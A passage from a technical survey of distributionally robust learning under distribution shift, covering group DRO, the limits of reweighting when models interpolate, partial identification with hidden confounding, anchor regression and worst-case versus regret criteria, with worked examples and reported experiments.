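*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) identifies a further problem for classification. Under the 0–1 loss, the worst reweighting moves weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, so the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error rate. With $\rho=0.5$, an ordinary error rate of 5% gives a worst case of about 38%, and 10% gives just under 50%. As long as the worst case stays below 100%, the two measures rank classifiers identically, so tuning $\lambda$ by worst-case validation error gives the same $\lambda$ as tuning it by ordinary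 validation error.

In practice, engineers train with smoother losses, and Hu and colleagues prove two theorems about them. The first assumes that $P$ is known exactly and that the learner can use any function. DRO with a standard classification loss then has a solution that predicts the most likely label under $P$ at every input, just as ordinary training does. The second, which covers finite data and restricted models, shows that any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers and doesn't in general lower the error rate under shift. In regression, however, the training loss is usually also the loss that matters at test time, so the steeper loss can give real robustness.

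These results depend on being able to reweight every example separately. Hu and colleagues instead sorted the examples into groups and let only the groups' proportions change. They tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the classes as groups. On seven of the eight, this version had a lower worst-case error over class proportions than ordinary training. On a dataset of letters, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. DRO without groups lowered the worst-case error only to 34.7%.

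### Group DRO

Suppose $P$ is a mixture of $K$ known groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_K$, and let $\mathcal U$ contain every mixture of them. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest one. DRO then becomes

$$\min_w\;\max_{k}\;L_{P_k}(w).$$

Group DRO's guarantee covers any change in the groups' proportions, including a test set that consists of a single group, but not a change in the distribution within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proposes a larger set of test distributions that allows for both kinds of change.

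Besides using groups, we can keep $\mathcal U$ realistic by describing shifts with a few parameters and limiting how large these can be. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) do this in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, to evaluate finished models rather than to train new ones. One of their examples is a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. The worst case over subpopulations of 20% is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They instead limit parameters such as the change in the log-odds that a doctor orders the test.

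Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the standard training algorithm for group DRO. It keeps a weight $\alpha_k$ for each group, starting with equal weights, and repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current loss $\hat L_k$ of each group on training examples.
2. Multiply each $\alpha_k$ by $e^{\nu\hat L_k}$, where $\nu$ is a step size.
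3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on $w$ to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_k\alpha_k\hat L_k$.

For example, with two groups whose losses are 0.2 and 1.2 and with $\nu=1$, the group weights go from one half each to 0.27 and 0.73. In practice the algorithm uses small batches of examples, and it takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. If the loss is convex and bounded, the worst-group loss of the average of $w$ over $T$ steps approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that on small datasets a high step size can collapse the weights onto a single hard group, and adds a penalty that pulls them towards equality.

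### Zero loss under every weighting

Neither version of DRO can choose among solutions that fit every training example with zero loss. Any weighted average of zeros is zero, so each of these solutions is optimal for every reweighting and every grouping. In the two-feature example, every point on the line $w_1+w_2=1$ has a worst-case loss of zero over reweightings of $P$, although the shifted errors of these points range from zero to infinity.

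A set $\mathcal U$ whose distributions can move the inputs does break the tie, though not necessarily in a helpful way. The Wasserstein distance measures how far inputs must move to turn one distribution into another. If the inputs can move a root-mean-square distance of up to $\rho$ while the labels stay the same, the worst-case squared loss in the two-feature example is

$$\big(|w_1+w_2-1|+\rho\,\|w\|\big)^2 .$$

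For $\rho<\sqrt2$, its minimum is at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the solution with the smallest norm. The test distribution is at distance 2, and using a set large enough to include it moves the minimum to $(0,0)$, which always predicts zero. The shifted error is 1 in both cases. The guarantee holds, but a solution protected against movement in every direction can't rely on the one useful feature.

Group DRO needs training data that include examples of the shift. In the two-feature example, training examples with opposite features make $(1,0)$ the only solution, but ordinary training then finds it too, no matter how few of these examples there are.

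The two methods can also agree on a bad model if the model is able to memorise. Take 100 training examples with $x_1=\pm1$, of which 90 have equal features and 10 have opposite ones. Give each example a private feature that equals $\sqrt{20}$ for that example and zero for every other input, much as the noise in a photograph is unique to it. Write $s=w_1+w_2$ and $d=w_1-w_2$. If the private features make up whatever the two shared ones leave unexplained, the squared norm of all 102 weights is

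$$\frac{s^2+d^2}{2}+\frac{90(1-s)^2+10(1-d)^2}{20}.$$

This is smallest at $s=0.9$ and $d=0.5$, or $(w_1,w_2)=(0.7,\,0.2)$. Both groups have zero training loss. New inputs have none of the 100 private features, so the loss is 0.01 on new inputs with equal features and 0.25 on new inputs with opposite features.

Gradient descent started from zero converges to this solution. Group DRO converges to it too, because every step is still a combination of the training inputs, even though reweighting changes how much each example contributes.

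If we remove the private features and add a penalty of $0.2\,\|w\|^2$, the model can no longer fit all the training data. Ordinary training again gives $(0.7,\,0.2)$, with a loss of 0.01 on the large group and 0.25 on the small one. Group DRO gives $(\tfrac56,\,0)$, with a loss of about 0.03 on each. The same weights must now fit both groups, and the penalty prevents an exact fit, so the solution depends on how much each group counts. Adding the penalty without removing the private features would not have helped the small group, because it would also have shrunk the useful weight. The small group's loss on new inputs would have stayed above 0.25 under any group weights.

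### The experiments of 2019

Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in large networks. They used three datasets in which a misleading attribute usually goes with the label, and made one group for each combination of attribute and label:

- Waterbirds contains photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show water birds on land.
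- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words usually accompany contradictions. The smallest group has 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs.

The table gives test accuracy on the worst group in per cent, with ordinary training before group DRO.

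| Dataset | Standard settings | Strong weight penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 / 76.9 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 / 41.1 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 / 66.4 | – | 66.0 / 77.7 |

Under standard settings, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Group DRO then brought no improvement on CelebA or MultiNLI but gained 17 points on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it brings no improvement under these settings. For the strong penalty, they raised the coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. A stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI.

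With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training reached only 35.7% accuracy on the worst group's training examples, because errors on a small group add little to the average loss. Group DRO reached 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this advantage remained on new images.

Part of the contrast in the table arises because regularisation makes ordinary training worse. A fairer comparison tunes each method separately for worst-group accuracy on validation data. In that comparison, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Giving all groups equal weight reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, but only 64.8% on MultiNLI.

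Small groups still overfit more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_k$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. If $C$ is too large, training favours small groups and performance on large ones suffers. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) applies the same adjustment with $C=5$.

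### Why reweighting converges to the ordinary solution

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) turned the interpolation argument into theorems in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.) The theorems cover any method that minimises a weighted training loss, even if the weights change at every step. This includes group DRO and DRO over KL neighbourhoods.

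The argument used for the private features also applies to a linear model with squared loss. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one of the weight settings that gradient descent can reach from a given start fits all the examples. Any reweighting method that reaches zero training loss from that start therefore ends at those weights. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model of 784 weights trained on six images of digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same weights.

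The result extends to extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training, provided the example weights converge to positive constants. Group DRO's weights plausibly do so once the model fits every training example, because each group's loss is then zero and its weight is multiplied by $e^0=1$. In classification with the logistic loss, a linear model's parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the classifier with the largest margin, again regardless of how the examples are weighted.

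A weak penalty hardly changes this. If a wide network trained with a penalty and squared loss gets its training loss below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. To have a larger effect, the penalty has to be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data, which agrees with the coefficients Sagawa and colleagues needed.

The theorems assume that training continues until it converges, so they don't apply when training is stopped early. Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a general remedy, citing benchmarks on which robust methods didn't clearly beat ordinary training even when stopped early. The theorems may also not apply to ordinary finite networks, because these can learn new features during training. The 17-point gain on Waterbirds under standard settings suggests that robust and ordinary training don't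 fully converge to the same solution in practice.

Other remedies change what determines the solution that training converges to. More varied training data or a better pretrained starting point changes that solution. Some losses require larger margins on small groups. For linear classifiers, a loss that decreases as a power of the margin, instead of exponentially, makes the classifier's final direction depend on the example weights.

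### When no interpolating method can succeed

A method that doesn't reweight examples might still find a better interpolating solution. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some problems none can. In their model, an example with label $y=\pm1$ has the input

$$x=y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta\,\mu_s+\text{noise},$$

where the core signal $\mu_c$ and the spurious signal $\mu_s$ are perpendicular. The number $\theta$ varies between environments, such as hospitals. The learner has labelled examples from two environments, one with $\theta=1$, and knows which example came from which. The robust error of a classifier is its highest error rate over all $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$.

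With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, a linear classifier with weights $w$ has the error rate

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu_c+\theta\,w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\|w\|}\right).$$

If $w$ depends on the spurious signal at least as much as on the core one, some negative $\theta$ makes the numerator zero, and the classifier does no better than chance. Wald and colleagues show that in some settings this happens, with 99% probability, to every learning rule that classifies all the training examples correctly with a given positive margin, however small.

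The proof first shows that, in very high dimensions, any part of $w$ that isn't a combination of training inputs has almost no component along either signal, so only the combination matters. It then shows that a combination that fits every example with a margin must include enough examples from the first environment that it also includes their spurious signal.

The settings have more dimensions than examples and a spurious signal sufficiently stronger than the core one. The result is most severe when the second environment has few examples. A classifier that uses only $\mu_c$ would fit all the training data and be robust, but the data aren't enough to pick it out from the many other classifiers that fit. This depends on the two directions being random. The theorem doesn't cover prior knowledge about these directions, which pretraining might supply, or nonlinear models.

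Giving up interpolation is enough to solve the same problem. Wald and colleagues fit one classifier for each of two environments on half the data. They use the other half only to choose how to weight the two classifiers, requiring the average combined output for positive examples to be the same in both environments. If $\theta$ is $1$ in one environment and $-\tfrac12$ in the other, the second classifier gets twice the weight of the first, and the spurious parts cancel. This second stage fits only two numbers, so it can't memorise its data.

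In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, group DRO and four other robust methods beat ordinary training in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, these five methods began to fit every example and their advantage faded, while the two-stage method stayed robust.

### Recent comparisons and the need for group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that balancing the classes or groups matched the best methods of the time. Last-layer retraining, which trains a network in the ordinary way and then fits a new final layer on held-out data, needs fewer labels. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it works mainly because the held-out data have a better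 balance of groups. It brought no improvement when the held-out data had the same balance as the training data. The best-performing version uses equal numbers of held-out examples from every group, so it needs group labels only for the held-out data.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared group DRO with last-layer retraining when data are very scarce. Most of their nine image tasks had 800 training images, with eight in each minority group. Averaged over the nine tasks, worst-group accuracy was 22% without correction, 36% with last-layer retraining and 48% with group DRO. When accuracy was averaged over groups instead, group DRO did better on five tasks and last-layer retraining on four. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, often only 32, instead of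 held-out ones.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method that Bender helped develop, reached 63% on the worst group. It generates altered images that change the model's prediction and asks a teacher to label them. In these experiments the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so the method had information that the others lacked.

The group labels must also describe the right groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built datasets in which a shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of one subgroup's examples and 80% of the other's. In their chest X-rays, the shortcut was a pacemaker and the subgroups were the two sexes. Reweighting the sexes cannot reproduce the test data, where the shortcut worked half the time, because it works 80% to 95% of the time in any mixture of the two. An engineer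 might still choose to group by sex, because a model that relies on pacemakers will do better on one sex than on the other. Groups defined by shortcut and label together can reproduce the test distribution. Of the 15 groupings tested, some made robust methods do worse than ordinary training.

Group DRO has also spread to language models. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists uses including choosing the mix of pretraining sources and learning from the preferences of different groups of people. The interpolation argument probably matters less in pretraining, where the loss stays well above zero and the sources compete for the model's capacity. Outliers are a bigger concern, because the worst case gives them the most weight. One variant discards some of the highest-loss examples.

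*BiasFlow* (2026) points out that high worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network's internal features are independent of the misleading attribute. A shift that changes the attribute in a new way could therefore still cause errors.

Even methods that train without group labels usually need them to choose the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose every compared method's final model by its worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues had found that group labels matter more for this choice than for training. In most of Delzer and Bender's tasks, the validation set had only two images from each minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Group DRO sometimes scored higher with automatically generated, partly wrong group labels than with the true ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute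 to the unreliability of selecting a model with so few images.

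## The best any method can guarantee when the training data leave the shift undetermined

To calculate a worst-case loss over test distributions, an engineer must know the correct labels under each one. In the two-feature example, the training data don't show the labels of inputs with opposite features, so a model's loss at test time is uncertain even if the engineer knows exactly which inputs to expect.

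The training data fit the rule $y=x_1$, the rule $y=x_2$ and every mixture $y=(1-a)x_1+ax_2$. At test time, where $x_2=-x_1$, the mixture gives the label $(1-2a)x_1$. A model with weights $(1-w_2,\,w_2)$ predicts $(1-2w_2)x_1$, so its shifted error is $4(w_2-a)^2$. If $a$ may be anything from 0 to 1, the worst shifted error for $w_2$ in the same range is

$$\max_{0\le a\le 1}4(w_2-a)^2=4\max(w_2,\,1-w_2)^2 .$$

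This is 4 for both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. It is smallest at the hedge $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, where it equals 1.

No algorithm can guarantee a mean squared test error below 1 under both rules. Let $p$ be a trained model's prediction at the test input $(x_1,-x_1)$. Its squared error is $(p-x_1)^2$ under the rule $y=x_1$ and $(p+x_1)^2$ under the rule $y=x_2$. The average of the two is $p^2+x_1^2$, which is at least $x_1^2$. The two rules produce identical training data, so the algorithm can't adapt $p$ to the true rule. Since $x_1^2$ averages 1 over test inputs, the mean error is at least 1 under at least one of the rules. This bound holds for neural networks and randomised algorithms as well as linear models, and more training data of the same kind doesn't lower it.

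The guarantee is weak because a model that always predicts zero also has a shifted error of at most 1. The hedge improves on that model only for inputs with equal features. If the truth is $y=x_1$, the hedge has a shifted error of 1, while $(1,0)$ would have had none.

Gradient descent from zero happens to find the hedge in the original units, but not after the change of units.

### Hidden confounding

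Kostin and colleagues study partial identification in a linear model with noise and several training environments, such as hospitals. In environment $e$, inputs and labels follow

$$x_e=\eta+A_e,\qquad y_e=w^{*\top}x_e+\xi .$$

Here $\eta$ is the ordinary variation of the inputs, $A_e$ is the shift specific to environment $e$, and $\xi$ is the noise in the label. The true weights $w^*$ and the joint distribution of $\eta$ and $\xi$ are the same in every environment, and $A_e$ is independent of both $\eta$ and $\xi$. One training environment, the reference, has no shift. The noise $\xi$ may be correlated with $\eta$, as happens under hidden confounding, when an unobserved variable influences both the inputs and the label.

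Suppose a model predicts how long patients stay in hospital from their dose of a painkiller. Both are measured relative to their averages, in units where the dose has variance 1 and the best-fitting slope in the training data is 1. This slope is the sum of the drug's true effect $w^*$ and the covariance between $\eta$ and $\xi$. The drug may lengthen the stay by one unit per unit of dose, with no confounding. It may have no effect, if severe illness leads to both high doses and long stays. It may even shorten the stay, if severity has a strong enough influence. These possibilities imply different lengths of stay at a hospital that gives everyone a larger dose regardless of severity.

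Kostin and colleagues call two accounts observationally equivalent if they imply the same means, variances and covariances of inputs and labels in every training environment. A second training hospital with a different dosing policy would separate the accounts of the painkiller. In general, comparing environment $e$ with the reference gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x_ey_e]-\mathbb{E}[x_0y_0]=\mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]\,w^* ,$$

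because the confounding contributes equally to both terms on the left and cancels. The training data therefore determine $w^*$ along the directions in which some training environment shifted the inputs, and leave it free along all perpendicular directions.

### The worst case over truths and shifts

Let a matrix $M$ limit the test shift $A$, so that the mean square of $A$ along any unit vector $u$ is at most $u^\top Mu$. The error of weights $w$ on a test example is $(w^*-w)^\top A$ plus the error that the model would have made without the shift. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up, and the highest loss over the allowed shifts is

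$$L_0(w)+(w^*-w)^\top M\,(w^*-w),$$

where $L_0(w)$ is the loss in the reference environment. Kostin and colleagues call this the robust risk. The training data determine $L_0$ but not always $w^*$. They therefore define the worst-case robust risk, which takes two maxima: over all $w^*$ that fit the training data, and over all allowed shifts. It would be infinite if $w^*$ could be arbitrarily large, so they assume that its norm is at most some constant $C$.

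Their main theorem gives this quantity in closed form. Split the limit on the shift into $M=\gamma M_{\text{seen}}+\gamma' RR^\top$. The first part covers directions that shifted during training, and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors along new ones. Let $w_S$ be the part of $w^*$ that the training data determine, and let $C_{\ker}=\sqrt{C^2-\|w_S\|^2}$ be the largest possible size of the rest. The worst-case robust risk is then

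$$L_0(w)+\gamma\,(w_S-w)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(w_S-w)+\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top w\|\big)^2 .$$

The last term accounts for the true weights being unknown. Along the new directions, they could have size $C_{\ker}$ and point exactly opposite to the model's.

The two-feature example is a limiting case without noise. With $C=1$, the possible truths are exactly the mixtures of $y=x_1$ and $y=x_2$, and $C_{\ker}=1/\sqrt2$. The new direction is $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the test inputs have mean square $\gamma'=2$ along it. For weights on the solution line, the first two terms vanish and the third is again $4\max(w_2,1-w_2)^2$.

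If $\gamma'=0$, every account that fits the training data gives the same robust risk. An engineer can then minimise that risk without knowing which account is true, and the best achievable risk levels off as the shift grows stronger. If the test shift includes new directions ($\gamma'>0$), the best achievable risk keeps growing in proportion to $\gamma'$. Kostin and colleagues prove that, above a certain $\gamma'$, the best model gives the new directions no weight, and its risk is $\gamma' C_{\ker}^2$ plus the lowest robust risk such a model can reach on the seen shifts.

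For the painkiller with $C=1$ and only the reference hospital in the training data, the worst-case robust risk of a slope $w\ge0$ is

$$(1-w)^2+\gamma'(1+w)^2+\text{noise variance}.$$

The best slope is $(1-\gamma')/(1+\gamma')$ for shifts up to $\gamma'=1$. For example, it is one third when $\gamma'=\tfrac12$. When $\gamma'$ is 1 or more, the best slope is zero, so the best model does not use the dose and predicts the average stay for everyone.

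The model allows only the inputs to shift, so it excludes some realistic shifts, such as to a hospital whose patients are more severely ill. The closed form depends on linearity, though the definition with two maxima doesn't.

### Where invariance-based methods fall short

Invariance-based methods use differences between training environments to find relations that stay the same. Kostin and colleagues analyse one of them, anchor regression, which protects against stronger versions of the shifts in the training data. It minimises the first two terms of their expression for the worst-case robust risk and leaves out the third. This risk therefore grows with $\gamma'$ at the rate $(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top w_{\text{anchor}}\|)^2$ for anchor regression, while the best possible rate for large shifts is $C_{\ker}^2$. The two rates are equal only if anchor regression happens to give the new directions no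 weight.

With only one hospital to train on, anchor regression has no shifts to learn from and gives a slope of 1, the same as ordinary regression. For $\gamma'=2$, its worst-case robust risk is 8 plus the noise variance, compared with 3 plus the noise variance for a model that ignores the dose. When the new shifts are very small, anchor regression is close to optimal because the term it omits has little effect.

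Kostin and colleagues checked the theory on synthetic data with 15 features and seven training environments, six of them shifted. They gave the true weights a norm of 10 and chose the part that the training data leave undetermined to be as harmful as possible. When the test shifts stayed within the six known directions, ordinary regression's error grew steadily with the strength of the shift, while the errors of the two robust methods, anchor regression and the minimiser of the worst-case robust risk, levelled off. When they added shifts in two new directions, every method's error grew linearly, but the minimiser's grew much more slowly than the other two and stayed close to the theoretical lower limit. They gave the minimiser the true strength of the new shifts, which an engineer would have to guess.

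### Tests on gene expression

The test on real data uses measurements of gene activity in 162,751 single cells. In some of the cells, researchers had used CRISPR interference to suppress one gene, which shifts that gene's activity. Kostin and colleagues chose 28 genes that are always active in untreated cells and predicted each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set consisted of 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed. This gave 84 training sets, three for each target gene.

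At test time, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had one of the other two predictor genes suppressed, a shift in a direction absent from training. Kostin and colleagues also varied the strength of the shift by keeping only the cells whose suppressed gene was closest to its normal activity, from the nearest 10% to the nearest 90%.

When no test cells were shifted in new directions, anchor regression and DRIG, an extension that also handles changes in variance, had the lowest errors. When 33% or more of the cells were shifted in new directions, both did worse than ordinary regression. The minimiser of the worst-case robust risk then did best, and its lead grew with the share of such cells. In Kostin and colleagues' plots, where mean squared errors run from roughly 0.1 to 0.5, its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts grew stronger, while the errors of the invariance-based methods rose considerably.

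The ranking supports the theory, even though the data may not be linear. But the last term of the worst-case robust risk shrinks weights along the new directions towards zero, much as a ridge penalty would, and the comparison doesn't include ridge regression. Part of the gain could therefore come from smaller weights in general. Kostin and colleagues also fixed the constants in advance at $C_{\ker}=1$ and $\gamma=50$, so the experiment doesn't show how sensitive the results are to these choices.

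### Variables that language models omit

Partial identification also arises when an engineer has unlabelled data from the target. Such data show how the inputs have shifted but, as *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) points out, they don't in general show whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies this problem for text. The usual correction weights each labelled training text by its ratio of target to training density. A doubly robust version adds a second model that predicts the loss, and remains valid if either the density ratio or the loss model is correct. Both the density ratio and the loss model use only a numerical representation of the text, so they omit whatever the representation loses and facts outside the text, such as who wrote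 it.

Let $g$ be the expected loss and $\alpha$ the density ratio given all relevant variables, and let $g_s$ and $\alpha_s$ be their counterparts given the representation alone. The error of the usual correction is the average over the training data of $(g-g_s)(\alpha-\alpha_s)$. Omitted variables therefore cause harm only if they affect the loss and also differ between training and target. Writing this average as a correlation times two typical sizes gives

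$$\text{target loss}\;\le\;\text{corrected estimate}+\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu .$$

The data determine $\sigma$, the typical error in predicting the loss from the representation, and $\nu$, the root mean square of $\alpha_s$. The other three are unknown:

- $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in the loss that the omitted variables would explain.
- $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which they would increase the mean square of the density ratio.
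- $\rho$ measures how strongly the two effects are correlated.

Suppose the corrected estimate of an error rate is 20%, with $\sigma=0.4$ and $\nu=1.5$. If $C_Y=C_D=0.5$ and $\rho=1$, the bound is 35%.

The bound assumes that the expected loss given the full set of variables is the same in training and target. It also assumes overlap, meaning that every combination of text and omitted variables that occurs in the target has positive probability in training. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the two-feature example, which the theorem of Kostin and colleagues covers by assuming a linear rule.

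Lin and colleagues first used the bound to evaluate GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on altered versions of competition mathematics problems. The usual correction was too optimistic, especially when the alterations changed a problem's logic rather than only surface details such as the numbers. They then increased $\rho C_YC_D$ until the bound matched the true performance. This step uses the target labels, so it measures how strong the omitted variables were and doesn't test whether an engineer could have predicted the drop.

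Lin and colleagues also trained models to minimise the bound. In their most controlled experiment, ten features of product reviews determined an artificial label, and they hid a random selection of these features in each of 100 runs. They trained the models on reviews of musical instruments and tested them on reviews of office products. When given the true values of $\rho$, $C_Y$ and $C_D$, the models trained to minimise the bound beat the doubly robust method, and the margin grew as the hidden features became more important.

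The experiments used two real tasks and 11 values of the product $\rho C_YC_D$, where zero gives the doubly robust method. The first task was to rate how positive a sentence sounds, with a shift in the feeling the writer meant to convey. The second was to detect hate speech, with training on Reddit and testing on Gab, another social media site. On both tasks, test performance improved and then declined as the product grew. The best value was about 0.8 for the first task and 0.06 for the second, so a value that suits one task can be far too cautious for another. The models were linear and used features based on word lists, so these results may not carry over to training a large language model.

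### Is the worst case too cautious?

The decline at high values supports a general objection to worst-case methods. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) acknowledges that robust training gives up some average performance and may not beat ordinary training if the actual shift isn't the worst one.

Hedging can raise the expected error. Suppose an engineer assigns 90% probability to the rule $y=x_1$ and 10% to $y=x_2$. The expected shifted error is lowest at $w_2=0.1$, where it is 0.36, compared with 1 for the hedge. But if the rule is $y=x_2$, the error at $w_2=0.1$ is 3.24. If the probability were well founded, I would choose the lower expected error unless a large error would be disastrous. The training data can't provide this probability because they are equally likely under both rules.

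Using only stable relations can also be too cautious. In the laboratory-test example of Thams and colleagues, a model that predicts disease from age alone has the same risk under every testing policy, but it ignores information that is useful when testing policies change only a little. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), which uses a causal diagram to bound the target risk, gives an example with three classifiers. The one that uses only the direct causes of the label has a loss of 20% in every domain. Another, which neither relies on the direct causes alone nor fits the training data best, comes close to the best possible result in every domain.

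Minimising the highest regret can reduce the excess caution. A model's regret on a test distribution is its loss minus the lowest loss any model could have had on that distribution. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) propose this criterion in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* and show that DRO doesn't guarantee a small regret on every distribution in its set.

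In the painkiller example with $\gamma'=2$, minimising the worst-case risk gives a slope of 0. If the drug's effect is 1, that model has a regret of 3 relative to the best model for that effect. Minimising the worst-case regret instead gives a slope of $\tfrac13$, with a worst-case regret of $\tfrac43$, but raises the worst-case risk from 3 to 4, leaving out the noise variance. In the noise-free two-feature example, the best possible loss is zero under every rule, so regret equals loss and the hedge remains the best choice.

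### Who sets the limits?

The more serious objection is that the guarantees depend on limits such as $C$ and $\gamma'$, which nobody knows. In the two-feature example, raising $C$ from 1 to 2 raises the hedge's worst shifted error from 1 to 7, but the hedge is still the best choice. Similarly, in the theorem of Kostin and colleagues, the best model for large new shifts doesn't depend on the exact values of $C$ and $\gamma'$. An engineer can therefore sometimes choose the right model without knowing its worst-case error. For small shifts, the choice does depend on the limits, as with the painkiller's slope.

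Knowing what kind of shift to expect can make worst-case solutions less conservative. In an example from *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024), one method allows for any distribution within some distance of the training data. As the inputs shift further, that distance has to grow, and the solutions become more conservative. A method that uses the fact that only the inputs shift avoids much of this conservatism.

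Past data can also suggest how strong a shift is likely to be. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) considers studies that test several hypotheses at several sites. It measures how much the results for earlier hypotheses varied between sites and uses the range that covers most of this variation to set limits for a new hypothesis. This works if results for the new hypothesis vary between sites about as much as the earlier results did.

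Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, take the limits from the differences between two training environments. They consider linear predictors but don't require a linear rule, a causal model or an unshifted reference environment. The inputs and labels need only have finite second moments. For a set of test distributions defined by these moments, the worst-case loss is exactly

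$$\tfrac12\big(L_1(w)+L_2(w)\big)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,D(w),$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses in the two environments. $D$ is a convex version of their difference, so that protecting against a larger difference never makes the problem harder to minimise. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary regression on the pooled data, and cross-validation selects $\gamma$ in practice.

If a second hospital shifted the painkiller dose by a mean square of 1, then $\gamma=3$ would protect against test shifts with a mean square of 2. But if the two features equal each other in both training environments, as they could in the two-feature example, no value of $\gamma$ brings test inputs with opposite features into the set. Cross-validation can't show that protection in that direction is needed either.

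Better data can remove the need for limits. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) uniquely determines the best predictor for the target by using proxies, which are indirect measurements of the hidden confounder. It assumes that only the confounder's distribution changes, while the inputs, labels and proxies keep the same relation to it. In the painkiller example, a nurse's rating of each patient's severity could serve as a proxy. The two-feature example has no confounder to measure, but one labelled test input with a nonzero $x_1$ would determine $a$.

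## Choosing among the candidates with data from the target

In the two-feature example, training fixes only the sum $w_1+w_2=1$. One noise-free test case with features $(x_1,-x_1)$ and label $y$ adds a second equation, $w_1-w_2=y/x_1$, and the two equations determine the weights. The weights are $(1,0)$ if the label is $x_1$ and $(0,1)$ if it is $-x_1$.

Noise only modestly increases the number of labels needed. Suppose $x_1=\pm1$ and the test labels carry independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$. After $n$ labelled test cases, the best-fitting model on the solution line has an average shifted error of $s^2/n$, not counting the noise itself. With $s=1$, so that the noise is as large as the signal, ten labels reduce this error to 0.1. The hedge $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which gives the best guarantee without labels, has an error of up to 1. If the only candidates are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$,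 three labels are enough to identify the right one with 96% probability at this noise level.

### How many labels separate two classifiers

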